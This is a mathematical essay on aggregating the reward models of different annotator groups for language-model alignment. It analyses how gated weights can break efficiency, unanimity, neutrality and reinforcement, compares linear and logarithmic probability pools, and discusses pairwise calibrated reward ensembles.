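Take reward scales of 2 and 3, β = 1 and a starting model that gives each colour the same probability.

| Model | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on group 1's reward | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Trained on group 2's reward | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.950 |
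| Weighted geometric mean, before rescaling | 0.151 | 0.011 | 0.185 |
| Trained on the gated reward | 0.436 | 0.032 | 0.532 |

The geometric mean is a compromise between the group models. For any distribution π′, the weighted average of its divergences from them, Σ g_k KL(π′ ‖ π_k), equals KL(π′ ‖ π) plus a constant, so the gated model π minimises that average. A consistent group has a more concentrated model, and moving away from it increases the divergence more, so the compromise lies closer to that group's model.

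A group can nearly veto an answer in this way, because it can give the answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero and no other group can give it a probability above one. With equal weights, an answer that has probability 0.9 in one group's model and 0.0001 in the other's has a geometric mean of 0.0095. An answer with probability 0.1 in both has a geometric mean of 0.1, so the gated model produces it about ten times as often.

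## Weights that change with the prompt or the answer

With fixed weights, a gated reward applies the same rule to every prompt. Most gates set new weights for each prompt, and some also vary them with the answer. Any gate's weights can change when developers retrain it on votes from new annotators. Varying the weights across prompts can leave every group worse off overall, varying them across answers can violate unanimity on a single pair, and retraining can violate reinforcement.

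### Two prompts that leave both groups worse off

Suppose rewards are comparable between groups A and B and across prompts. On each of two prompts, the model can give a neutral answer worth 0 to both groups or an alternative that helps one group and hurts the other. The gate gives more weight to whichever group the alternative helps.

| | A's reward | B's reward | A's weight | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
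| Alternative on prompt 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Alternative on prompt 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | | |

The alternative beats the neutral answer both times. Each choice is efficient on its own, because switching to the neutral answer would help one group and hurt the other. But both groups end up with −2, whereas two neutral answers would have left them at 0.

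The gate weighs one group's gains against the other's losses at a different rate on each prompt. On prompt 1, A's weight is 0.9, so a gain of 1 for A outweighs any loss to B smaller than 9. On prompt 2, the weights are reversed. Consider an alternative on prompt 1 that gives A a gain of 1 and B a loss between 1 and 9, and an alternative on prompt 2 that does the same with the groups swapped. The gated score favors both alternatives, but together they leave both groups worse off. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this still happens when the loss is between 1 and 1.5.

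Constant weights prevent this. If A's weight is w on both prompts, the alternative scores w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3 on prompt 1 and 1 − 4w on prompt 2. It wins the first only if w is above 3/4 and the second only if w is below 1/4. More generally, let f(x) be the frequency of prompt x and y(x) the model's answer. Group k's average reward is

U_k = Σ f(x) r_k(x, y(x)), summed over prompts

When the weights are fixed, choosing the answer with the highest Σ w_k r_k on every prompt also maximises Σ w_k U_k. No other set of answers can then give every group at least as much on average and some group more, because that would raise Σ w_k U_k. When the weights vary, the separate choices no longer maximise any such total.

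The converse also holds when there are finitely many prompts and answers and the model can randomise. The average rewards that two groups can get then form a polygon (a polytope with more groups), and every efficient point maximises some weighted sum of those rewards with fixed positive weights. A gate with varying weights is therefore efficient only if some fixed positive weights would also make all its choices optimal.

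The failure does not depend on the two prompts being equally common. If prompt 1 makes up 80% of the traffic, the gate gives A an average of 0.2 and B −2.2. Giving the alternative half the time on prompt 1 and never on prompt 2 would raise A's average to 0.4 and B's to −1.2, which is better for both.

Training can make both groups worse off than under the starting model. If that model picks the alternative half the time, each group's total over the two prompts is −1. Training on the varying gated reward with β = 1 raises the alternative's probability to σ(0.6) = 0.65 and lowers each total to −1.29. With constant weights of one half, the alternative's gated reward is −1, so training lowers its probability from one half to 0.27 and raises each total to −0.54.

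### Electing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief

The same problem arises in elections that fill several posts. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, describe three voters choosing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with two candidates for each post. Each winner gets two of the three votes, and each voter backed two of the three winners. But if each voter cares more about the one post where their candidate lost than about the other two together, all three would prefer the team of losers.

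They prove that this problem affects almost every rule that decides each post using only the voters' rankings for that post. With at least three posts, or two posts and at least three candidates for one of them, the only such rule that is always efficient is a dictatorship. The proof assumes that each voter's ranking for one post doesn't depend on who fills the others, so the result doesn't rely on voters wanting particular combinations of people.

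*Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that a rule for voting on yes-or-no proposals guarantees efficiency exactly when the overall outcome is always some voter's favourite. Among anonymous rules that treat each proposal separately and identically, only majority rule does this, and only with two proposals and an odd number of voters. Majority rule is also efficient if every voter cares equally about all the proposals. But *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* finds that the share of possible preferences for which proposal-by-proposal majority voting is efficient becomes negligible as the number of proposals grows.

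The theorem doesn't apply to the fixed-weight sum because the sum uses the sizes of rewards, which can reflect how much a group cares about one prompt compared with another. Rescaling the rewards separately on each prompt removes that information. Suppose there are three groups with equal weights and three prompts, each with a neutral answer that gives every group 0 and an alternative that gives one group −3 and the other two 1 each. A different group loses on each prompt. On the original rewards, the alternative scores (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, so the neutral answer wins. If each group's rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on every prompt, the alternative scores 2/3 and the neutral answer 1/3. The alternative then wins on all three prompts, and every group ends with a total of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 in original rewards. Keeping the weights constant doesn't prevent this, because the rescaling has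 already changed the groups' effective weights.

### When a varying weight repairs the scale

A gate can undo this kind of rescaling. Suppose that group k has utility u_k(x,y), comparable across prompts, but its reward model divides it by a factor m_k(x) that depends on the prompt. The group's effective weight is then g_k(x)/m_k(x), just as it was g_k/τ_k when the factor was noise. The gate repairs the scale if g_k(x) is proportional to w_k m_k(x), with the same w_k on every prompt, because the ratio between any two groups' effective weights is then constant. In the last example, rescaling divided the loser's utilities by 3 and the others' by 1. Gate weights of 3/5 for the loser and 1/5 for each of the others give the alternative a score of 2/5 and the neutral answer 3/5, so the neutral answer wins again. If the ratio between two groups' effective weights varies across prompts, the gate distorts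 the scale and can produce the two-prompt failure.

The same test applies when a prompt affects some groups more than others. Suppose a question about wheelchair access matters three times as much to wheelchair users as a typical question. If their rewards for different answers are already three times as far apart as usual, a higher weight counts their stakes twice. If the rewards reflect only how consistently these users choose between answers, as Bradley-Terry rewards may, a higher weight could account for the stakes that the rewards leave out. The developer needs evidence of the stakes besides the rewards to know which case applies.

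Wang and colleagues argued that fixed coefficients were "too rigid" and designed ArmoRM to weigh safety less on maths problems. But comparable rewards would achieve much of the same effect without a gate. If all the answers to a maths problem are safe, their safety rewards are almost equal, so a constant weight on safety barely affects the ranking. Lowering the weight helps when the safety reward is unreliable on maths and varies for reasons unrelated to safety.

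Expertise is a better reason for varying the weights, provided that the groups want the same thing. If each group's reward estimates one shared quality with independent errors, the most accurate weighted average weights each group in proportion to one over its error variance. Groups with error variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and these can properly change between recipes and legal advice, as the groups' expertise does. When groups want different things, a noisier group can instead need more weight to restore its utility. A gate trained only to predict votes cannot distinguish annotators' disagreements about facts from disagreements about what they want.

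Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a different argument for shifting weights, based on disagreement about facts. Suppose that each group judges a policy by its own beliefs. An efficient policy maximises w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B], where E_k is an average under group k's beliefs. After an observation o, the part still to be maximised is

w_A P_A(o) E_A[u_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[u_B | o]

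Each group's weight has therefore changed in proportion to P_k(o), the probability it gave to the observation, so the group that predicted better gains influence. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case because its weights are fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes such an arrangement as implicitly settling bets between the parties.

Treating the prompt as the observation gives the same weights as the two-prompt example. Suppose the groups start with equal weights and each is 90% sure that the next prompt will favour it. On prompt 1 the new weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, which normalises to 0.9 and 0.1. Each group expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per prompt, so both would agree to the arrangement. If the prompts are in fact equally common, each group loses 1 per prompt on average. Developers can count how often each kind of prompt occurs, so they have little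 reason to let groups bet on it.

Some preferences concern the pattern of decisions, and no weights, fixed or varying, can capture them. For example, someone may want a chatbot's political jokes to target each party equally often without having a view on any particular joke. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable and include proportionality and equal treatment among them. They prove that comparisons made one prompt at a time reveal nothing about the most strongly inseparable priorities, even to an analyst who knows that such priorities may exist. Their model concerns a single person, but group reward models have the same problem because they learn from the same kind of comparison.

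### Reaching more outcomes is not the same as choosing well

A recent result on merging language models seems to favour weights that vary with context. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) trained a separate expert version of LLaMA-2 7B for each of several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. A gate blends the experts layer by layer, using each layer's internal state to set that layer's coefficients. The team evolved a population of gates by repeatedly combining and altering them, and discarded a gate if another did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The weights a user gives the objectives then determine which of the surviving gates is used.

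The paper proves that context-aware gates can reach a strictly larger set of average rewards than fixed coefficients can, and that no fixed coefficients dominate some of the new points. The proof relies on a measurement showing that the best coefficients differ between prompts. For each preference, the team searched for the best coefficients on each prompt. This raised utility by up to 13.1% on a safety task and 24.7% on summarisation, compared with setting the coefficients equal to the preference weights. These figures can overstate the benefit of adapting to the prompt, because the preference weights need not be the best fixed coefficients.

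Letting the weights vary does not shrink the reachable set, almost by definition, since a gate that ignores the context is a special case of one that uses it. But the additional outcomes can be worse than the old ones. In the two-prompt example, fixed weights can produce totals for A and B of (1, −3), (−3, 1) or (0, 0). Varying weights add only (−2, −2), which is lower for both than (0, 0).

*Evolutionary Soups* filters out outcomes like this because it compares gates by their average rewards over many prompts and discards the dominated ones. It also keeps the user's weights on the objectives the same for every prompt and varies only how the experts are combined, so its result supports adapting the combination to the prompt while keeping those weights fixed. ArmoRM's gate changes the weights themselves, and its training loss compares answers to one prompt at a time.

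Discarding dominated gates still leaves a choice between very different models. In response to a question about how to hack a computer network, the gate selected for helpfulness alone produced advice on attacking one. The gate selected for equal weights on helpfulness and safety produced a refusal and suggested legitimate resources. Neither gate was dominated, so neither is preferable on grounds of efficiency.

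### Scoring each answer with its own weights

A gate may also see the answer it is scoring, as in *PrefMoE*, where the experts are meant to capture the different criteria that annotators use. *UMM-RM* (2025) routes each token of the text to different experts inside the network, alongside a shared expert whose weight is fixed. *PrefMoE* is closer to a gated reward because the experts in *UMM-RM* are parts of a network rather than separate reward models.

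With answer-dependent weights, unanimity can fail on a single pair. Suppose that group 1 gives answer a a reward of 2 and answer b a reward of 1, while group 2 gives them 10 and 9. Both prefer a. If the gate scores a entirely by group 1 and b entirely by group 2, a gets 2 and b gets 9, so b wins. Writing g_k(y) for the weight that group k has when the gate scores answer y, the difference between the two scores is

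R(a) − R(b) = Σ g_k(a)(r_k(a) − r_k(b)) + Σ (g_k(a) − g_k(b)) r_k(b)

The first sum is positive whenever every group prefers a. The second is zero if the weights are the same for both answers, but otherwise it can have either sign and any size. In the example, the first sum is 1 and the second is 1 − 9 = −8. A partial shift in weight between groups is enough to cause the failure. If group 1's weight is t higher when the gate scores a than when it scores b, the difference is 1 − 8t, so b wins whenever t exceeds 1/8.

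The second sum also makes the ranking depend on the arbitrary constant in each group's rewards, which cancels when the weights depend only on the prompt. Subtracting 8 from all of group 2's rewards makes them 2 for a and 1 for b, the same as group 1's, and a then wins by 2 to 1.

Setting each group's average reward to zero would fix the constants and, with only two answers, restore unanimity, but with three answers it may not. Suppose group 1 gives a, b and c rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and group 2 gives them 5, 4 and −9. Both averages are zero and both groups prefer a to b, but the same gate still uses group 1's reward for a and group 2's for b, so it scores a at 1 and b at 4. The averages also depend on which answers are on the list, so adding or removing a losing answer could change the winner.

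If developers train the gate and the rewards together, as in *PrefMoE*, the votes can influence the constants, but the gate may then encode preferences that no group has. Suppose group 1's reward is 0 for every answer and group 2's is 10 for every answer. Both groups are indifferent, but the gated reward is 10 g_2(y), so the ranking depends only on the gate. Such a model could predict pooled votes well, but we would learn nothing about the groups from its group rewards.

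Neutrality also fails, because exchanging the two answers on every ballot does not change the winner. After the exchange, group 1 gives a and b rewards of 1 and 2, and group 2 gives them 9 and 10. Everyone now prefers b, and the gate scores a at 1 and b at 10. Answer b wins, as it did when everyone preferred a. A gate whose weights depend only on the prompt cannot favour an answer in this way, because exchanging the rewards also exchanges the scores.

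Choosing weights for each pair, and applying them to both answers, avoids some of these problems. The constants cancel, and if everyone prefers one answer in a pair, that answer wins. But the pairwise results may not form a ranking. In the colour example, everyone prefers red to green, so red beats green. If the gate follows group 1 on green against blue and group 2 on blue against red, then green beats blue and blue beats red, and the three results form a cycle.

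### New annotators and re-estimated weights

Developers fit a gate's weights to data and add more data over time. The same answer may come first under a gate fitted to votes collected in spring and under another fitted to votes collected in autumn. If so, reinforcement requires that answer to come first under a gate fitted to both sets of votes.

With fixed group rewards and label-share weights, this always happens, because each answer's combined score is a weighted average of its two scores, as under Borda. It is not guaranteed when weights are estimated in other ways. To stop small samples from producing extreme weights, statisticians often add a fixed number of imaginary observations to each category. Suppose the developers add 50 imaginary labels to each colour group, and both reward scales are 1.

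| Data | Labels from group 1 | Labels from group 2 | Group 1's weight | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20 | 80 | 70/200 = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Autumn | 20 | 80 | 70/200 = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 40 | 160 | 90/300 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Red wins in spring and autumn, but blue wins when the developers combine the data. The two batches are identical, so doubling the electorate was enough to change the winner. This happens because the imaginary labels make the weights more equal, and their effect shrinks as real labels accumulate.

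With two groups, each comparison between answers is linear in group 1's weight, so the weights at which a given answer comes first form a single interval. Reinforcement can therefore fail only if the combined weight lies outside the range between the spring and autumn weights, as it does here. MiCRo's entropy term does not cause this failure, because it is part of the average loss and so keeps the same strength as the data grow.

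The fault arises because the weight of a single person's label changes, which the theorem by Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi rules out under Extended Pareto. A label from group 1 carries 2.15 times the weight of a label from group 2 in each separate batch, but 1.71 times in the combined data. A weaker version of the axiom requires only that merging two coalitions never reverse a preference they share. Under a somewhat stronger condition on the variety of preferences, this version allows one more kind of rule, which sorts people into tiers and averages the preferences of the highest tier present. A gate that counts only doctors' votes whenever doctors have voted would qualify.

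A new annotator's vote for one option can also count as support for another and change the winner. In the version of the colour example with reward scales of 1 and 1.5, blue leads red 0.50 to 0.40. Suppose a sixth annotator prefers blue but belongs to group 1 by age or nationality. If the developers update the weights to one half each without refitting group 1's reward, red leads 0.50 to 0.25.

Even methods without a gate can make a model less likely to give an answer when a voter who ranks that answer first is added. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) tested for this in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, using OpenAI's CoVal dataset of 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four answers and averaging about 17 voters. In one case, an extra first-place ranking lowered an answer's probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27. The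 new voter raises the answer's Borda count by more than any rival's, but the gaps between fitted rewards do not always move the same way.

At DPO's default setting, such failures, or the reverse failure for last-place rankings, occurred in roughly 14–20% of the sets where one voter could noticeably change the result. Those sets were a minority, and the starting models often put almost all their probability on one answer. When the starting model gave all four answers equal probability, the team found only negligible failures. A rule that applies the exponential directly to Borda scores never fails in this way.

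### Neural networks trained to vote

These examples show what learned weights can do, but not what training usually produces. Experiments on networks trained as voting rules offer some evidence about the latter. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this research aims to learn a rule from data while steering it towards a chosen compromise between axioms. One motive is that some attractive rules are too slow to compute exactly in large elections.

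In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, a 2025 paper for the COMSOC workshop on computational social choice, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three kinds of neural network to pick winners from complete rankings. Two were standard designs, a multi-layer perceptron and a convolutional network. The third turned each ranking into a vector and averaged the vectors, which guarantees anonymity. In the first experiment, they trained the networks on simulated elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates, using the winners under plurality, Borda or Copeland as the correct answers. They then tested each axiom on 400 elections, reshuffling each election 50 times to check anonymity and neutrality.

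The networks were accurate but often broke the symmetry axioms. When the averaging network learned plurality, it picked the wrong set of winners in 4.6% of elections and failed neutrality in 19.5%. An election fails neutrality if even one result in 50 is inconsistent. If errors had occurred independently in the reshuffled copies at the 4.6% rate, about 90% of elections would have failed, so the mistakes must cluster in certain elections. All the networks satisfied unanimity in every test.

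A second experiment added copies of the training elections with the candidates or voters relabelled. The networks then needed less original data, but the copies did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity. In the third experiment, the networks had no example winners and trained directly on penalties for breaking axioms, with up to 55 voters and five candidates. The researchers also averaged the output of one version of the averaging network over every relabelling of the candidates, which guarantees neutrality. The table gives the percentage of applicable elections in which each rule satisfied each axiom.

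| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Unanimity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Averaging network, neutral version | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

The neutral version did slightly better than Borda and nearly matched Stable Voting, a recent rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. It was also a new rule, since it disagreed with the most similar known rule in about 9% of elections. It scored perfectly on anonymity and neutrality because both were built into it, whereas the perceptron was trained with a penalty for violating anonymity and still violated it in more than a fifth of cases. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) also builds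 both properties into its networks, and trains them against voters who misreport their preferences.

This is a reason to guarantee the axiom through the gate's structure, for example by hiding the answer from the gate, rather than hope that training will teach it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested their networks for unanimity one election at a time, so those results are less reassuring. A gate with varying weights can pass every such test and still leave all the groups worse off across prompts.

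## Averaging the groups' choice probabilities

A gated choice probability, which MiCRo fits to votes, averages the groups' probabilities instead of adding their rewards. Write Δ_k for group k's reward gap between answers a and b, and ΔR for the gap in gated reward. Then

P(a preferred to b) = Σ g_k σ(Δ_k)

If the logistic function were a straight line, this average would exceed one half exactly when a had the higher gated reward. The function is nearly straight around zero but flattens on both sides, so large reward gaps count for less in the average than in the sum.

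### When averaging and adding disagree

The straight-line approximation used to compare the sum with Borda gives a bound here too. If M is the largest gap that any group has between the two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) − 1/2 = ΔR/4 + error, with |error| ≤ M³/48

The average therefore favours the answer with the higher gated reward whenever the gated rewards differ by more than M³/12. When every group's gap is large, each probability is close to 0 or 1, so the average is close to the total weight of the groups that prefer a. Averaging behaves like adding rewards when choices are noisy, and like a weighted majority vote among the groups when they are consistent.

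Both cases appear in the colour example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, where

P(blue preferred to red) = 0.4 σ(−2 s1) + 0.6 σ(s2)

With both scales at 3, this is 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.953 = 0.57, so blue wins, although red has the higher gated reward. With both scales at 1, it is 0.4 × 0.119 + 0.6 × 0.731 = 0.49, so red wins narrowly. The winner changes at a scale of about 1.3. Noise alone reverses the majority because it disrupts close comparisons more than distant ones. Red and blue are neighbours in group 2's ranking but two places apart in group 1's, so extra noise takes more votes from blue than from red.

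The next table gives the weight that group 1 needs for red to beat blue when both groups have the same scale.

| Scale of both groups | Adding rewards | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Averaging also limits the influence of accidental differences in scale. For a unanimous group, weakening the penalty on large rewards from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.001 raised the fitted gap from 2.1 to 5.8. That nearly triples the group's influence on a sum but raises its choice probability only from 0.89 to 0.997. The same limit applies when a large gap reflects high stakes, so a minority that stands to lose a great deal cannot outweigh a larger group that chooses consistently, even if the larger group has little at stake.

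### Averages that no single reward can reproduce

Under a single Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add up along a chain of answers. The average of several such models generally doesn't follow this rule. With both scales at 3, the average probability that blue beats red is 0.57, and the average probability that red beats green is 0.95. A single model with these probabilities would have reward gaps of 0.29 and 3, which add up to 3.29, so blue would beat green with probability 0.96. The average probability is 0.62, because group 1 prefers green to blue.

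Fang and colleagues describe the relevant property, strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, each with probability at least one half, then a beats c with a probability at least as high as either of those. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property. It follows from having few parameters, since n answers have only n − 1 independent reward gaps but n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities. Ten answers, for example, have 9 gaps and 45 probabilities.

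An average can even go round in a circle. Take three equally weighted groups, each with rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for its first, second and third choices:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Blue | Green |
| B | Green | Red | Blue |
| C | Blue | Green | Red |

Groups A and B each prefer red to blue by a gap of 3, and group C prefers blue by a gap of 6. Red therefore beats blue with probability (0.953 + 0.953 + 0.002)/3 = 0.64. By the same calculation, blue beats green and green beats red, each with probability 0.64. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Halpern and colleagues point out can arise even when every individual annotator is consistent.

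The gated rewards tie because each colour receives 3, 0 and −3 once. If group A's scale rises slightly, to 3.1, red has the highest gated reward, even though green still beats red 64% of the time. Adding rewards always produces a ranking, but in a case like this a small difference in scale determines which colour comes first.

With noisy choices, two groups are enough for a cycle. Suppose group 1 has weight 0.4 and gives red, green and blue rewards of 3, 0 and −3, while group 2 has weight 0.6 and gives them −1, 0 and 1. The rankings are exact opposites. Then

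P(red preferred to green) = 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.54

P(green preferred to blue) = 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.54

P(blue preferred to red) = 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.53

Group 1 chooses so consistently that it has nearly its full influence even between neighbouring colours. Group 2 is much less consistent between neighbours than between the two extremes, so its larger weight prevails only when the extremes are compared. If both groups always followed their rankings, group 2 would win every comparison and there would be no cycle.

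### From a table to a decision

Gated choice probabilities therefore form a table of pairwise results, which is not yet a voting rule. Developers need another step to get a ranking or a trained model from the table. Halpern and colleagues cover three common ones: fitting a single reward model to the table, counting majority wins, and looking for a policy that no other policy beats.

Fitting a single reward model to the averaged choice probabilities is the same as fitting one to pooled data, except that the gate's probabilities replace the vote shares. The fitted reward therefore ranks answers by their Borda scores, with each group weighted by its gate probability.

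Counting majority wins gives the Copeland rule, with a majority defined as more than half of the gate-weighted probability rather than more than half of the annotators.

Developers can find an unbeaten policy with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the pairwise probabilities as payoffs in a game between two language models and trains towards its equilibrium, usually by having a model play against its own earlier versions. For a single prompt with a short list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Its majority margins are also gate-weighted, since each margin, 2P − 1, is the weighted average of the groups' own margins.

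| Next step | Colour example, scales of 1 | Colour example, scales of 3 | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit one reward model | Red | Red | Red, narrowly |
| Count majority wins | Red | Blue | Three-way tie |
| Find an unbeaten policy | Red | Blue | Red 37%, green 26%, blue 37% |

In the middle column, red wins under Borda and blue wins under both other rules, although all three use the same table of probabilities. In the last column, the lottery gives green 26% even though neither group ranks it first, because green loses to red but beats blue. That share is hard to defend as a compromise, since the cycle that produces it exists only because group 2 chooses less consistently than group 1.

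Suppose each group reward reproduces its group's choices. If the gate's weights equal the groups' shares of the labels, the average matches the pooled votes, and all three steps give the same result as they would without a gate. The gate can therefore change the outcome only if its weights differ from those shares.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians face a similar choice when they combine experts' forecasts. A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products to add up to one. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the theory of both in 1986. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls their review the earliest comprehensive mathematical treatment.

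A gated choice probability is a linear pool of the groups' probabilities for one pair, and adding rewards is a logarithmic pool. If group k prefers a with probability p_k, the Bradley-Terry model gives p_k/(1 − p_k) = e^(Δ_k), so

Π (p_k/(1 − p_k))^(g_k) = e^(Σ g_k Δ_k) = e^(ΔR)

The left side is the odds on a under a logarithmic pool, and the right side is the odds on a under a Bradley-Terry model with the gated reward. For red against blue with both scales at 3, the linear pool gives red 43% and the logarithmic pool gives it 65%. The geometric mean from training on a gated reward is the same logarithmic pool, applied to whole distributions over answers.

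When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling rules that satisfy two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and an event that every expert considers certain must remain certain. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, credit this result to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). McConway also showed that the first condition, independence, is equivalent to requiring that merging outcomes before pooling give the same answer as merging them afterwards.

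For example, suppose one language model gives red, green and blue probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the linear pool gives "not red" a probability of 0.55 whether we merge green and blue before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 0.6 if we merge them before pooling and 0.575 if we merge them after.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. Updating every expert's forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), the logarithmic pool is the only one that combines this property with two others. It preserves unanimous forecasts, and each outcome's pooled probability, before rescaling, depends only on that outcome and the probabilities experts gave it.

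Training a language model on a shared reward c(y), say for safety, multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β c(y)), just as evidence multiplies a forecast by a likelihood. Suppose two models give a safe answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and safety training multiplies its odds by nine. Under equal-weight logarithmic pooling, the safe answer has a final probability of 0.9 whether training comes before or after pooling. Under linear pooling, its final probability is 0.9 if training comes after pooling but 0.74 if it comes before.

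No pool has both advantages except one that follows a single expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected to judging pools by this conflict. A pooled forecast isn't any person's own belief, so it doesn't have to behave like a personal belief.

### How far the axioms carry over to pairwise choices

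The classic theorems concern probabilities for every event that can be formed from a set of outcomes, whereas a gate handles only events such as "red ranks above blue". Dietrich and List cover this case. They assume that each person's pairwise probabilities are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over complete rankings would produce them, and they require the same of the pooled probabilities. Besides independence, they also require that if everyone's probabilities allow certainty about one comparison given another, the pooled probabilities must allow it too, and likewise for several such certainties at once.

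Only linear pools satisfy these requirements when there are three or more answers. Other pools also satisfy them when there are two, so the requirements give no reason to prefer averaging to adding if developers look at only one pair of answers.

A logarithmic pool applied pair by pair can give probabilities that no distribution over rankings could produce, even when each group's own probabilities are coherent. Any complete ranking makes at most two of the statements "red beats blue", "blue beats green" and "green beats red" true, so coherent probabilities for the three add up to at most 2. Suppose one group has probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Both sets are coherent and add up to exactly 2. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 0.809, 0.809 and 0.414, which add up to 2.03 and are therefore incoherent. The linear pool's probabilities still add up to 2.

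The theorem does not prove that adding group rewards is wrong, because it applies to rules that accept every coherent set of opinions, and Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent groups like the one with three probabilities of 2/3. When each group fits a Bradley-Terry model, the gated reward defines another Bradley-Terry model, so its probabilities are coherent. The problem matters when a group is divided, because a single reward then misrepresents that group's choices before the gate combines the rewards.

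Dietrich and List interpret the probabilities either as beliefs about which ranking is correct or as degrees of preference. A group that chooses red over blue 73% of the time is not necessarily 73% confident that red is better. External Bayesianity is attractive when groups are learning about a common fact, but groups with different values may have no such fact to learn. In that case, it guarantees only that a shared reward has the same effect whether it is added before or after the groups' probabilities are combined.

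Dietrich and List compare their result with Arrow's theorem. Their independence condition corresponds to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and preserving certainty corresponds to unanimity. If every input and output must be a definite yes or no, a weighted average works only when one person has all the weight, which makes that person a dictator. Allowing probabilities removes this restriction, but a gate avoids it only while its output remains a table of probabilities. Adding green to the list doesn't change the averaged probability for red against blue, but it can change the order of red and blue once developers convert the table into a Borda ranking.

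### Ensembles whose votes match the population's

A developer can also choose the rewards themselves so that the table comes out right. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this without group labels or annotators' identities. They look for an ensemble of k rewards r_j with weights α_j, in which each reward casts its whole weight for the answer it scores higher:

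P̂(a preferred to b) = Σ α_j, summed over the rewards with r_j(a) > r_j(b)

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between P̂ and the population's true vote share, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model, is at most ε. Doubling a reward does not change its vote, so reward scales do not affect the table.

A small ensemble is enough to approximate the population's choice probabilities. One can be built by picking k annotators at random and giving each one's own reward a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers a, the ensemble's share is the average of k independent draws, so its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) rewards, rounded up, are enough for a mean squared error of at most ε, however many annotators or answers there are. For example,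 25 rewards are enough for ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points.

The argument shows that such an ensemble exists but gives no practical way to find it, because nobody observes the annotators' full rewards. For one prompt with m answers and known vote shares, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards can match the shares perfectly, but even then finding them is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues therefore train rewards one at a time, fitting each new reward to the error left by the earlier ones and then adjusting all the weights.

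They trained ensembles of eight rewards, starting from Llama-3 8B, on four datasets with several votes per pair. The votes came from people in three of the datasets and from ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. In every dataset, two to four rewards were enough to get a lower error on held-out prompts than any single reward casting hard votes could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The rewards also ranked new answers differently from one another, although they differed least in the smallest dataset, which concerned summaries of Reddit posts.

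That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, a hard vote for the majority has a squared error of 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 55% has an error of 0.0025. The experiments show that several hard votes describe disagreement better than one, but not that an ensemble describes it better than a single model that predicts probabilities.

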